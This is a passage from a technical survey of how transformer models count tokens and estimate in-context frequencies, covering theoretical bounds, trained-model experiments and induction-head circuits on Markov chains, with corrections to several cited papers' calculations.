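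Together, these two observations are enough evidence that a head counts. However, they concern only one model, and a match in behaviour is weaker evidence than a full account of the weights. Zsámboki, Fraknói and colleagues (2025), in *Do Attention Heads Compete or Cooperate during Counting?*, object that the study gives example implementations of the two strategies without proving that training produces them, so the strategies remain hypotheses about what the models learned.

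The same architecture can learn different counting strategies. In an earlier study, *A phase transition between positional and semantic learning in a solvable model*, Cui, Behrens and colleagues (2024) trained a one-layer transformer with positional encodings on the histogram task and found that it could solve the task in two different ways. The attention weights hardly depended on the tokens in one solution, as in inventory-based counting, but varied strongly with them in the other, as relation-based counting requires.

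All of these results come from short inputs. Behrens and colleagues extended their experiments only as far as 30-token sequences and two-layer models. Accuracy at a single length can't show whether a model separates matches cleanly from other tokens or has fitted its output layer to that length. The MLP's task also gets harder as inputs get longer.

### Fewer dimensions than tokens

One-hot vectors need as many dimensions as there are distinct tokens. With fewer dimensions, the vectors can't all be perpendicular, so some pairs of different tokens have nonzero dot products. For 32 unit vectors in eight dimensions, at least one pair must have a dot product with an absolute value of 0.31 or more.

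Without softmax, these overlaps are added directly to the count. If a token occurs once and each of the nine other tokens has a dot product of 0.31 with it, the total is 1 + 9 × 0.31 ≈ 3.8, almost 4 instead of 1. Overlaps of opposite sign can cancel, but how much they cancel depends on which tokens appear together, and that changes from one sequence to the next.

Softmax can suppress the overlap if the head first multiplies all scores by 10, so that a match scores 10 and an overlapping token 3.1. The overlapping token gets about a thousandth of a match's weight, and nine of them together add 0.009 to the denominator. The BOS weight is again almost exactly 1/(k + 1) if BOS has the same score as a match.

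This is why the required embedding size can be far below T. Five binary digits are enough to give 32 tokens different codes. If the digits are +1 and −1, a code's dot product with itself is 5, and with any other code it is at most 3. The minimum difference is 2 for codes of any length, and a sharp softmax can turn it into a clear separation. A few more coordinates can set the score for BOS and pass its attention weight to the neuron.

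Behrens and colleagues give two lower bounds on the embedding size for this situation, but they seem to have calculated both values one too low. For T = 32 and L = 10, the first formula gives 7.2, so at least 8 dimensions are needed, and the second gives 6 + 2 = 8. The paper prints 7 for both and repeats the number in an appendix. The difference doesn't affect the argument, since 8 is still a quarter of the alphabet size.

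A softmax sharp enough to remove the overlap also removes the non-matching tokens as a possible reference, which gives a model with small embeddings a second reason to use BOS.

### Layer normalisation and linear outputs

Behrens and colleagues' analysis leaves out layer normalisation, which rescales every vector to a standard size and so might erase a count stored as a vector's size. Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm*, studied this in a model with one softmax head and no MLP. The task is to count the spaces in a string of spaces and letters, where all letters share one embedding. A boundary token at the end of the string serves the same role as BOS.

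Suppose the boundary token gets γ times as much attention as a single space, and let S and B be the vectors for a space and the boundary token. If the letters' vector is zero once normalisation has subtracted the mean, the head's output with n spaces is

(nS + γB) / (total attention before softmax normalises it).

Letters add only to the denominator. Layer normalisation then rescales the vector to a fixed length, which cancels the denominator and removes the effect of the letters. Only the direction of nS + γB remains. If S and B are perpendicular and equally long, this direction makes an angle of arctan(n/γ) with B, so the angle encodes the count, as it encodes depth in Yao and colleagues' bracket network.

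Shaffy and colleagues compared two ways of reading the count. A classifier outputs one score per count, as in the histogram models, and only has to tell neighbouring counts apart. A regression model outputs a single number and rounds it, so equal steps in the count must produce equal steps in the output. Regression works only on a small, nearly straight part of the arc.

Trained models with layer normalisation after attention showed this difference. For strings of up to 1,000 characters, the regression model packed all 1,001 possible counts into an arc of 0.0002 radians, while the classifier spread them over 1.7 radians. But the classifier's best and second-best scores differed by as little as one millionth. One of its three training runs got every possible input right, and the other two reached 99.99% and 99.8%. These runs used 64-bit arithmetic, so they provide little evidence about whether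 a model with ordinary 16-bit numbers could do the same.

Without layer normalisation, a regression model has to compute the number of spaces, n, from their share of attention, n/(n + γ), where γ is the boundary token's attention weight relative to that of one space. This share is nearly proportional to n only if γ is very large. For strings of up to 250 characters, γ must exceed about 15,000, so the boundary token keeps at least 98% of the attention. Gradient descent raised γ slowly. After 20 million updates, average accuracy on unseen inputs was about 99%, but only one of six runs produced outputs that rounded to the correct count for every input.

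### Counting inside marked regions

In the tasks so far, every copy of a token counts, wherever it is. In Golkar and colleagues' contextual counting task, the counting head also needs information about which of four bracketed regions each copy belongs to. Their best model computes this information with another average.

In the first layer, each one attends only to the brackets before it. Inside the r-th region there have been r opening and r − 1 closing brackets. If the attention is uniform, the opening brackets' share is

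r / (2r − 1),

or 1, 2/3, 3/5 and 4/7 for the four regions. Between regions the two kinds of bracket are equally common, so the share is exactly 1/2. Each one thus carries a label for its region, which the next layer can match against its query. In the trained model, the ones formed separate groups by region after this step, and those between regions fell together in a single group.

The causal mask matters for this step because without it, every 1 would attend to all four pairs of brackets and get the same share, 1/2. Positional encodings could replace the mask in principle, but Golkar and colleagues proved that imitating it exactly with absolute positions requires at least as many embedding dimensions as there are tokens in the sequence. Their models without a causal mask failed to learn the task. The histogram task doesn't require a mask because order is irrelevant to it.

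Positional encoding also made a large difference among the causal models. Models with absolute positions did much worse than the best models without positional encoding, and attended to particular positions even though no position is special in the task. The best RoPE model put most of its attention signal into the coordinates that rotate most slowly with distance, so it behaved almost like a model without positional encoding. Models with ALiBi, which penalises attention to distant tokens, performed better as the penalty became weaker.

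The model's last step resembles the linear scoring in the histogram construction. Its decoder had no MLP, so the score for each possible count was a weighted sum of two fixed numbers, one from the ones and one from BOS. As the possible count increases, one of these numbers rises and the other falls. When the input contains more ones, the weights shift and the highest score moves to a larger count. Golkar and colleagues also trained models with an MLP in the decoder and found similar attention patterns.

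### Sixteen heads for one comparison

The constructions in this section use one counting head, but practical transformers have many heads. Different heads could compute different parts of the count, for example with one measuring the ones and another the zeros, or they could all perform the same calculation.

Zsámboki and colleagues tested this on a version of the majority task with noise. The input contains zeros, ones and twos in any order, followed by an equals sign. The model must output one symbol if there are more ones than zeros and another if not, then an end token. The models had one attention layer, no MLP and no positional encoding. The training strings had up to 100 zeros and 100 ones, and the test strings had between 151 and 200 of each, so a good score required generalising to larger counts. Models with 16 heads and an embedding dimension of 32 almost always came close to perfect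 accuracy.

Zsámboki and colleagues fitted a separate linear classifier to each head's output. About half of these classifiers were more than 98% accurate, about 40% were close to guessing, and few were in between. Combining two heads rarely improved on the better one. The heads therefore behaved mostly like an ensemble for the same comparison, with little sign that different heads handled different parts of it.

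Whether a head succeeded depended on its attention weights. Successful heads attended roughly uniformly to the relevant tokens, zeros and ones, and gave twos less than a tenth as much weight. In one of these heads, a zero had 0.95 times the weight of a one and 40 times the weight of a two. Failed heads either attended to the twos, which added noise, or weighted zeros and ones so unequally that their output hardly varied.

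Exact equality isn't necessary. If a zero has r times the weight of a one and twos have none, the ones' share of the attention is

ones / (ones + r × zeros).

With equal numbers of zeros and ones, this is always 1/(1 + r), so a threshold at that value separates the two cases for any fixed r. Zsámboki and colleagues confirmed this by overwriting the attention weights in a trained model. With the weight on twos set to zero, almost every head supported near-perfect accuracy when r was between about 0.1 and 10. The values learned by the heads had little effect. A head that has to give BOS the same attention as each counted token would not have this tolerance if its output layer relies on one particular ratio.

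The model's own output layer made poor use of the good heads. With all other heads switched off, 15 of the 16 heads gave only 50% accuracy, and accuracy became high only when most heads were active. Each head's contribution favoured one answer regardless of the input, and these biases cancelled only when enough heads were combined. According to Zsámboki and colleagues, the biases arise because the same output weights must also produce the end token after the answer, and the biases help with that. The model therefore needed many heads more because of the answer's format than because of the counting.

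### How often training finds a counter

A single head with one dimension can solve this noisy majority task, and Zsámboki and colleagues gave explicit weights for one. Training produced such a head only when the embedding was larger than necessary. The table shows runs with one head of dimension 1. A head is perfect if its output allows 100% accuracy.

| Embedding dimension | Runs | Heads above 98% | Perfect heads |
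|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 650 | 0.6% | 0% |
| 2 | 300 | 9.7% | 1.7% |
| 8 | 100 | 48% | 9% |
| 32 | 100 | 74% | 17% |

Training heads together did not help them learn. With an embedding dimension of 2, heads trained alone were more than eight times as likely to be perfect as heads trained in groups of 64. A large model may still succeed more often because it has more heads and needs only some of them to work.

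All the one-dimensional models trained with Adam on the plain majority task succeeded, perhaps because the task has no third symbol to ignore and no end token to produce.

Success in larger models also depends on the random starting weights. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) trained transformers whose restricted design allows their weights to be translated into a readable program. The experiments covered 48 configurations, with up to four layers and five random seeds each. The best model for the histogram task got every token in every test sequence right. On the double histogram, the best model got 97.45% of sequences completely right, but with other seeds this figure was as low as 32.0%.

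Training also progresses unevenly. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) trained a two-layer transformer with one head per layer to read 16 tokens from an alphabet of 12 and then output their 16 counts one after another. Early in training, the model repeated the same number almost every time. After training, the first layer's attention linked each output position to the corresponding input token. This step identifies the token to count, so it has to happen before the model can compare that token with the others. Behrens and colleagues' models don't need this step because they output each count at the position of the token being counted.

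Models that write text can also count in a series of steps instead of making a single comparison. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers from scratch to count records scattered through a longer text, either answering directly or listing the records first. Models that answered directly attended broadly to all the records at once, much like the matching heads in relation-based counting. Models that wrote the list attended to one record at a time and tracked their progress through the list. Both patterns emerged from ordinary next-token training.

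## What exact counting costs with long inputs and large vocabularies

A counting method that works on ten tokens from an alphabet of 32 can become too expensive when inputs are longer or tokens more varied. In the February 2026 version of their paper, Yehudai and colleagues work out how the cost depends on the input length n, the vocabulary size m and the embedding dimension d. They study two tasks:

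- Query count: output how often the last token occurs in the sequence, including that last occurrence.
- Most frequent element: output the count of the most common token.

In "b b b a c a", the last token is "a", which appears twice, so the query count is 2. The most frequent element is "b", with a count of 3.

Yehudai and colleagues show that both tasks have simple solutions if the embedding dimension d is at least the vocabulary size m. They argue that exact counting becomes practically unlearnable for large vocabularies once m exceeds d, as it does in ordinary language models. According to *Understanding Transformers and Attention Mechanisms* (2026), Llama 3 70B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and 8,192 dimensions, and Gemma 3 27B has a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens and 5,376 dimensions.

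### The histogram solution

When the embedding dimension d is at least the vocabulary size m, a transformer can use inventory-based counting. The token embeddings are perpendicular, the query and key matrices are zero, and an MLP with d neurons extracts the last token's frequency. Yehudai and colleagues write the attention head's output as a sum of embeddings, but softmax gives an average. The model therefore still has to multiply the frequency by the input length n to get the count, which is easy only if n is fixed or the model can compute it.

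If m exceeds d, some embeddings overlap and distort the result. Suppose the model reads a token's count as the dot product of the summed embeddings with that token's own embedding. For embeddings of length 1 and m ≥ 2d, some pair of tokens must have a dot product of at least 1/√(2d − 1) in absolute value. If the input consists of c copies of one token in this pair and n − c copies of the other, the reading is wrong by at least

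(n − c) / √(2d − 1).

With d = 64, n = 100 and c = 50, the error is at least 4.4, so the model's count is either at least 54.4 or at most 45.6 instead of 50.

Yehudai and colleagues state that the error is at least of order √n. They get this rate by setting n = d in the proof, which makes the error about 0.35√n. If d stays fixed, the error grows in proportion to n. But the bound describes a worst case, built from the two most similar tokens. In Llama 3 70B, the same kind of bound gives a minimum overlap of only about 0.011, so up to about 100 copies of the most similar token would be needed to shift a count by 1.

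### CountAttend

For d < m, Yehudai and colleagues propose a relation-based method that they call CountAttend:

1. The query and key matrices give high scores to the c copies of the last token and low scores to all other tokens, so each copy gets a weight of about 1/c.
2. A positional tag puts a 1 on the last token in a coordinate that is 0 for every other token. In that coordinate, the head outputs the last token's weight, 1/c.
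3. The MLP inverts 1/c to get c.

In "b b b a c a", each "a" has attention weight 1/2, and the inverse of that weight is the count, c = 2. The tagged token serves the same purpose as BOS but is also a match, so its weight is 1/c rather than 1/(c + 1).

The method needs few dimensions because softmax can suppress overlaps. Let a match score T and any other token at most T × J, where J is the largest dot product between two different embeddings of length 1. The non-matching tokens then add at most n × e^(−T(1 − J)) to the recovered count. To keep this below one half, T must exceed

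ln(2n) / (1 − J).

| Largest overlap J | Score needed for n = 1,000 | Score needed for n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.6 | 14.5 |
| 0.5 | 15.2 | 29.0 |
| 0.995 | 1,520 | 2,902 |

Random embeddings keep J moderate. If each coordinate is +1/√d or −1/√d at random, the largest overlap is of order √(log m / d), so d only has to grow with the logarithm of m. By this argument, fewer than 230 dimensions are enough to keep the overlaps among a million tokens below 0.5.

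The required score rises quickly as the embeddings get closer together. At an overlap of 0.995, two embeddings are only 0.1 apart, and the required score for 1,000 tokens rises to 1,520. bfloat16 stores numbers of that size in steps of 8, so rounding can erase the gap of 7.6 between a match and its nearest competitor.

### Scores that grow with length

The factor ln(2n) remains even without any overlap. In a model with fixed weights, the gap between attention scores is bounded. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues prove in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) that every attention weight must then shrink in proportion to 1/n as the input grows. Their result holds for every head that attends to the whole input, at any depth, if the vocabulary is finite.

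They also measured the gap between the highest and lowest score in each head of two Gemma models on about 4,000 tokens of code. In Gemma 2B, the average gap was 5.69 and the largest was 14.78. With a gap of 5.69, about 150 non-matching tokens add one half to a count. Exact counting over 4,000 tokens requires a gap of about 9, so a typical head's gap is too small, but some heads could do it.

A model can also multiply its attention scores by a factor that depends on length, as Chiang and Cholak did for reading a string's first bit. If the factor is s × ln n, the non-matching tokens add at most n^(1 − s(1 − J)) to the count. This bound shrinks as n grows if s(1 − J) is above 1. Developers already use such factors for long texts. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, prove for a simplified model that log n is the critical rate. If the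 factor grows more slowly, all token vectors collapse towards the same direction, and if it grows faster, each token attends only to itself.

Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, show that how fast the scaling factor should grow with input length n depends on how many tokens score close to the maximum. When they tested Qwen-7B-Chat beyond its training length, it predicted text best with a factor that grew roughly as (log n)² to (log n)^2.5. In a small GPT model trained from scratch, the learned factors grew only about as √(log n). If the other tokens score a fixed gap below the matches, counting requires a factor that grows as log n, and a scaling rule chosen for general text prediction may not grow at that rate.

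### How wide the inverting MLP must be

A transformer's MLP usually has one hidden layer. A ReLU neuron outputs its input if it is positive and 0 otherwise, so an MLP with ReLU neurons has a piecewise linear output, and each neuron adds at most one bend.

Yehudai and colleagues compute c from 1/c using a function made of plateaus. For each possible count k, four neurons output k when the weight is near 1/k and 0 elsewhere, so n possible counts take 4n neurons. An exact output requires a width of order n, because the points (1/k, k) lie on a curve that bends everywhere. A straight line can pass through at most two of them, so fitting all n takes at least n/2 linear pieces.

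They claim the same growth for outputs that only need to be within one half of the right count, but the proof contains an error. It assumes that no straight piece can cover the counts from k − 3 to k. Yet a line through the points for counts a and b overshoots the curve between them by at most

(√b − √a)².

Between counts 7 and 10, the line overshoots by at most 0.27. An overshoot of up to 1 is acceptable, because lowering the line by one half then leaves every value within one half of the true count. One piece can therefore run from one square number to the next. The line from 81 to 100 gives 91 at a count of 90, or 90.5 after lowering. About √n pieces are necessary and sufficient. For n = 10,000, exact outputs need at least 5,000 pieces, while outputs that will be rounded need about 100.

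Extra depth reduces the cost further. Telgarsky (2017), in *Neural networks and rational functions*, shows that deep ReLU networks can approximate 1/x on the interval from 1/n to 1 with a number of neurons polynomial in log n. The construction uses the series

1/x = c × (1 + (1 − cx) + (1 − cx)² + ...),

where c is now a constant that the network chooses. The series converges quickly when cx is close to 1, so the network switches between about log n values of c according to the size of x. This requires depth that also grows with log n. With a fixed number of layers, Telgarsky's lower bound on size is a power of the required accuracy, and that power falls as layers are added. The large width is therefore a cost of shallow MLPs, and a transformer with many layers could spread the inversion over several of them.

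A steep slope is harder to avoid if the output is a single number. Between counts n − 1 and n, the weight changes by 1/(n(n − 1)) while the output must change by 1, so the MLP needs a slope of about n².

### A lower bound for fixed dimension

Yehudai and colleagues also prove a lower bound that is meant to cover transformers of any depth. They compare inputs in which N copies of one token come before a final query token. The correct count is N + 1 if the query is the same token and 1 if it is a different one. When the two tokens have nearly equal embeddings, a network that responds smoothly must give similar answers in both cases, so at least one answer is badly wrong.

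Let the embeddings have length at most R, and let K₁ and K₂ limit how strongly the value matrices and the MLPs can magnify a difference. For H heads per layer and L layers, some input then has an error of at least

N/2 − (H K₁ K₂)^L × R / (m^(1/d) − 1).

The last factor comes from a packing argument, which shows that m vectors in a ball of radius R can't all be more than 2R/(m^(1/d) − 1) apart. For fixed d, m^(1/d) grows with m, so the subtracted term shrinks and the guaranteed error approaches N/2. The paper's comment on the formula incorrectly describes m^(1/d) as approaching 1 when m increases. That happens when d increases, and the bound then becomes too weak to imply any error.

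The packing argument is already weak at ordinary sizes. With d = 64 and m = 512, m^(1/d) is 1.10, and the argument guarantees only that some pair of vectors is within about 20R, when any two vectors in the ball are within 2R anyway. It adds information only if m exceeds 2^d, which is 65,536 for d = 16, so it provides no evidence for a threshold at d = m.

The dependence on N, by contrast, holds even with a vocabulary of two tokens. The embeddings are at most 2R apart, but the output has to change by N, so a network with a fixed limit on how much its output can change for a given change in input must fail at some length. The histogram solution also has this problem because it has to multiply a frequency by n.

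The theorem's proof treats all copies of a token as identical vectors, but a positional tag or a BOS token breaks that assumption. Sharp attention scores can then change the reference's weight greatly even if two token embeddings are almost equal, as in CountAttend. To rule this out, the theorem would also need to limit the queries and keys, which it does not.

### Finding the largest count

Finding the most frequent element is harder because the model has to compare the counts of all tokens. Yehudai and colleagues prove a limit on one-layer transformers for this task that holds for weights of any size. The proof uses a problem from communication complexity, the study of how many bits two people must exchange to compute something together.

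Alice and Bob each have a yes or no for the same n items and want to know whether they both have a yes for any item. In the worst case, they must exchange at least n bits. They can turn the problem into a counting task by writing a token for each item. For item j, both write sⱼ for yes, while for no Alice writes yⱼ and Bob writes zⱼ. If Alice has yes, no, yes and Bob has no, yes, yes, the sequence is

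s₁ y₂ s₃ z₁ s₂ s₃.

The highest count is 2 because both have a yes for item 3. Without a shared yes, every token would occur once.

If a one-layer transformer could find the highest count, Alice and Bob could run it together. Each head's output is a ratio of two sums over positions, so Alice only needs to send Bob her part of each sum. With h heads, d numbers per head and p bits per number, the messages take about d × h × p bits. This product must therefore grow at least in proportion to n, or to m if the vocabulary is smaller than the input. A larger MLP doesn't help, because attention limits how much information reaches it.

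One head with 64 dimensions and 16-bit numbers can carry about 1,000 bits, so the limit matters only for inputs with many different tokens. The limit also doesn't apply to deeper models, because their layers pass on a vector for every position. Two layers can solve the task by computing each token's count and then attending to the largest. When d = m, one layer is enough if the MLP's width is of order m².

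### What the trained models did

To test the theory, Yehudai and colleagues trained small transformers with 16, 32 or 64 dimensions on query counts, using inputs of 50, 100 or 200 tokens and vocabularies of 16 to 512. They ran each setting with five random seeds and divided the absolute error by the expected count. Errors rose steadily with vocabulary size until the models did no better than a baseline that always guesses the average count. Models with more dimensions beat the baseline up to larger vocabularies. With 100-token inputs and 64 dimensions, more layers and heads also reduced the error, but the error still rose with vocabulary size.

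Yehudai and colleagues call this a sharp transition at d = m, but a steady rise that extra layers can delay looks more like a gradual loss. The largest vocabularies are also a poor test of counting. With 100 tokens drawn from 512 kinds and the query guaranteed to appear, the correct answer is 1 in about four cases out of five, so always guessing 1 is hard to beat.

In another experiment, they trained models on inputs of 50 tokens from a vocabulary of 32 and tested them on inputs of up to 400 tokens. The error jumped as soon as inputs exceeded 50 tokens. Untrained position embeddings alone could explain this, because the models learned a separate embedding for each position and training never adjusted those beyond position 50.

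Tokens absent from training caused a similar problem because their embeddings were also untrained. When Yehudai and colleagues represented tokens by fixed random vectors or by a single continuous number, the models could count these unseen tokens, and the absolute error stayed flat as the vocabulary grew.

Even models with three layers and three heads barely beat the baseline at counting the most frequent element in inputs of 50 tokens with a vocabulary of 16. Their embeddings had at least 16 dimensions, enough for a solution to exist, but training did not find it. Zhou and colleagues trained transformers to name the most frequent token without giving its count, and those models did much better.

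Yehudai and colleagues also tested four pretrained models with 2 to 4 billion parameters: Phi 3.5 Mini, Qwen 2.5 3B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. The models had to answer directly with one number. The lists had 5 to 30 items drawn from two, four or eight different numbers, with ten lists per setting. Llama's and Gemma's errors grew sharply as the lists got longer. Errors also grew for Qwen and Phi, whose training data contained more code, mathematics or synthetic reasoning, but they were much smaller.

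When Gemma could write out its reasoning, it still got worse on longer lists. In one case it wrote a short program and invented the output, giving 10 instead of 11. In another it added an extra item while going through the list and reached 7 instead of 6.

Crowded embeddings probably did not cause these errors, because the lists contained at most eight different numbers and the models have thousands of dimensions. The models are small and old by 2026 standards, and Yehudai and colleagues leave open how models with more than 100 billion parameters behave.

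Newer small models do well on the related task of counting all the items in a list. In *The Position Curse* (2026), Qwen3.5 models counted lists of up to 20 items with 78% accuracy at 2 billion parameters, 96% at 4 billion and 100% at 9 billion. Models still miscount longer lists. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) measured the length at which models stop giving the exact number of identical items in most attempts. Turning on reasoning brought no median improvement in 77 matched comparisons.

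### How much of the failure is architectural

Yehudai and colleagues describe the failure on longer inputs as "an inherent property of the architecture". Whether this is true depends on assumptions about weights and numerical precision.

If a transformer stores every number in a fixed number of bits, it can't count exactly on arbitrarily long inputs, whatever its vocabulary. *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022) proves that such a transformer can attend to only a fixed number of tokens, because smaller attention weights round to zero. Li and Cotterell (2025), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, determine exactly what these transformers can still do. Without positional encodings, they can check whether something has occurred earlier and combine such checks, but they can't compare counts that grow without limit.

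These limits apply to very long inputs. In the 16-bit format float16, a uniform weight rounds to zero only beyond about 30 million tokens. Neighbouring counts become indistinguishable much sooner, at about 180 in bfloat16, but that is far above the 30 items in the tests of pretrained models. The errors in those tests must therefore come from what the models learned.

With unlimited precision, the dimension limits largely disappear. For inputs of fewer than 100 tokens, one could give three tokens the values 1, 100 and 10,000 in a single coordinate. A sum of 30,201 would then mean that they appear 1, 2 and 3 times, respectively. Kozachinskiy (2024) points out more generally in *Lower bounds on transformers with infinite precision* that one softmax layer can encode the whole input in this way, and a large enough MLP can then compute any function of it. Lower bounds for such models must therefore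 assume a limit on the MLP's size.

Dooley, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers*, prove that some yes-or-no functions of the counts of six symbols cannot be computed by any real-valued transformer of fixed size. For inputs of length n, the six counts have on the order of n⁵ possible combinations, and a function can assign yes or no to each one independently. Adjusting a transformer's parameters can set at most on the order of n⁴ of these answers independently. The proof shows that such functions exist without identifying one, and it does not imply that finding a single count is difficult.

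Precision that grows with log n is a middle case, and there transformers can do more with counts than compare them. Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025), in *The Counting Power of Transformers*, prove that uniform attention and one end marker are enough to test any polynomial inequality between counts. Their method multiplies by averaging. To test whether the number of b's is at most the square of the number of a's, it works as follows:

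1. A uniform head computes the frequencies a/N, b/N and 1/N, where N is the length including the end marker.
2. The MLP writes a/N at every "a" and 0 elsewhere. Another uniform head averages these values to get a²/N².
3. In the same way, it writes 1/N at every "b" and averages to get b/N².
4. The last MLP compares the two results, and N cancels out.

For "aabbb", N is 6 and the model compares 4/36 with 3/36, so it accepts. Each additional power requires another layer and divides the smallest possible margin by N.

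Sälzer and colleagues trained transformers without positional encodings on this test and on versions with powers from 1 to 5. Accuracy was at least 99% on strings of up to 500 letters, the lengths used in training, and at least 94% on strings of 501 to 1,000. This is evidence against a general inability to use counts on longer inputs. However, the alphabet had only two letters, and the construction gives every token its own dimension, so the experiment didn't test crowded embeddings. The models also gave only yes-or-no answers. Getting an exact count from such answers would require a separate threshold for nearly every possible count, so the number of thresholds would again grow in proportion to n.

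## Predicting the next token from frequencies in the context

A language model outputs a probability for each possible next token. Frequencies already have that form, so for this task the model doesn't need to turn an average back into a count. One head with uniform attention gives a simple prediction, and a second layer can improve it considerably.

### From an average to a prediction

As in inventory-based counting, a head with uniform attention averages one-hot tokens into a list of their frequencies. The frequencies sum to one, so they form a probability distribution, called the unigram distribution of the context. For the context "a b a c a b b a", the head outputs 1/2 for "a", 3/8 for "b" and 1/8 for "c". A model that uses this output directly will predict "a" next.

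In this sequence, however, "a" never follows "a". Taking the same average over only the positions right after an earlier "a" gives a better prediction. These are positions 2, 4 and 6, which hold "b", "c" and "b", so the average is 2/3 for "b" and 1/3 for "c". These are the bigram frequencies for the current token.

Selecting the positions that follow earlier occurrences of the current token takes two layers, because a token's embedding doesn't contain the token before it. In the first layer, a head at each position attends to the previous position and copies the token there into separate coordinates. In the second, a head compares the current token with these copies, gives all matching positions the same high score, and averages the tokens at those positions.

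| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | a | b | a | c | a | b | b | a |
| Copy of the previous token | § | a | b | a | c | a | b | b |
| Attention from position 8 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

The BOS token § gives a softmax head at position 1 a preceding token to copy. Without it, the head could only copy the token at position 1 itself, and the second layer would count a false match.

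Earlier research had found circuits of this kind, called induction heads, in language models. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. A statistical induction head averages over all earlier occurrences.

In both cases, the output layer applies a softmax to its logits, so the logits should be the logarithms of the frequencies. An MLP can approximate these logarithms. Zero has no finite logarithm, which is one reason to add a small constant to every count. The BOS token can supply this constant.

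### Markov chains as a test bed

Researchers study this kind of prediction with Markov chains, random processes whose next state depends only on the current one. A table of transition probabilities defines each chain. If every training sequence comes from a new random chain, a model can't memorise the tables and has to estimate the probabilities from the context. As a sequence gets longer, its unigram frequencies approach the share of time the chain spends in each state, and its bigram frequencies approach the transition probabilities.

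In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) wrote down weights for the two-layer calculation above, with three coordinates per state, one each for the token, the copy of the previous token and the average. They also trained two-layer transformers without MLPs on chains with two or three states. The trained models came close to the best possible predictions, and by the end of training their attention matched this construction. One-layer models did not reach this solution.

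The models went through three stages. At first they gave every state the same probability. Then they predicted from unigram frequencies, and the loss hardly improved for a long time. Finally the loss dropped quickly as the predictions switched to bigram frequencies. Models trained on sequences where each state depends on the previous two went through four stages, ending with trigram frequencies. They needed several heads per layer to reach the last stage, since models with one head per layer did no better than predicting from bigram frequencies.

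Unigram prediction may slow learning. When Edelman and colleagues trained models on chains whose unigram frequencies carried no useful information, the long plateau disappeared and the models learned faster, even when tested on the original kind of chain. This comparison also changes the training data in other ways, so it suggests but doesn't prove that unigram prediction causes the delay.

### Four phases in a two-layer transformer

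If the training data contain only a limited number of chains, a model can also use the context to identify which of them produced the sequence, then retrieve that chain's transition probabilities from its weights. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, studied when a model does this. Their chains have 10 states, and their sequences are up to 256 tokens long. Their 64-dimensional transformer has two layers, each with attention and an MLP. The main experiments used between 8 and 1,024 training chains.

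They found four phases, reproducing a pattern from earlier work. The phases differ in whether the model uses single states or pairs, and in whether it estimates probabilities from the context or recalls them.

| Phase | First attention layer | Rest of the calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram estimation | Averages over almost all positions | MLP1 maps the frequencies to logits |
| Unigram recognition | Averages over almost all positions | Both MLPs use the frequencies and the current state to recall stored probabilities |
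| Bigram estimation | Attends to the previous state | The second attention layer averages the states that followed the current one |
| Bigram recognition | Attends to the previous state | The second attention layer averages over all pairs, and MLP2 recalls stored probabilities |

The model starts with unigram estimation, whatever the number of training chains. With fewer than about 94 chains, it then moves to unigram recognition and gradually to bigram recognition. It predicts well for the chains it was trained on, but not for new ones. With more chains than that, it switches abruptly from unigram to bigram estimation, which also works for new chains.

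That may not last, because at intermediate numbers of chains the model eventually starts to memorise them and gets worse on new ones. Gibson and colleagues estimate that memorisation no longer happens above about 7,000 chains, where the model can't store them reliably. They extrapolated this figure from how the time before memorisation grew with the number of chains. A second extrapolation, from the share of chains the models memorised, gave about 5,000, so the threshold is only a rough estimate.

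Recognising a chain takes less context than estimating its bigram frequencies. With 128 chains, an ideal predictor that recognises chains from pairs nears its best performance after about 100 tokens. One that estimates bigram frequencies needs about 10,000 tokens to perform comparably.

### Tracing the circuits

Attention maps alone can't show which information a model uses, so Gibson and colleagues treated the transformer as a network of 23 connections between its parts, including separate inputs to the queries and keys. They ran the model on 512 sequences and recorded the vector each connection carried. They replaced the vector on one connection with its average over all the sequences, which removed any information about the particular input, and measured how much the predictions changed.

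In the unigram estimation phase, predictions depended mainly on the connections from the first attention layer to MLP1 and from MLP1 to the output. Connections that carried the current state had almost no effect, as expected for a predictor that ignores order. This is direct evidence that training can produce an inventory-based counter.

The bigram estimation circuit was a textbook induction head, except that the second attention layer took its queries, keys and values mainly from MLP1 instead of directly from the tokens and the first attention layer. Gibson and colleagues suggest that MLP1 cleans up or re-encodes the pairs before the comparison.

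They also cut all connections outside each circuit at once. The reduced models kept much of their performance, except on bigram recognition with 64 or 128 chains. There, the circuit explained the predictions poorly, and adding connections helped only gradually.

### Why training stays at unigram frequencies

Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, explain the plateaus by the shape of the loss function. They prove that, in a simplified two-layer transformer, solutions that use too few preceding tokens are near-stationary points. The gradient at these points approaches zero as the sequences get longer and the attention weights get sharper, so training makes little progress there.

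The gradient for each weight is the prediction error times the weight's effect on the log-probabilities, averaged over the data. At the unigram solution, this effect depends on the chain but not on the current token, so the errors, which vary with the current token, cancel in the average. In the example above, a probability of 1/2 for "a" is too high after "a" and too low after "b" or "c", but right on average. Every small change to the weights therefore improves some predictions as much as it worsens others.

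In their experiment, predicting the next token required the previous two. Both heads of the first layer began with uniform attention. At the next plateau, both attended to the previous token, which gave bigram predictions, and later one shifted to the token before that. The theorem explains why training slows down at such points but not how training leaves them, and it applies only in the limit of long sequences.

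Gibson and colleagues' analysis covers the departure. They reduced the induction head to two main numbers. The first, δ, measures how strongly the first layer prefers the previous position. The second, β, measures how strongly the second layer prefers positions whose copied token matches the current one. Each is useful mainly in combination with the other, so at the plateau, where both are zero, neither should grow. But sequences of finite length N create two small biases in the right direction:

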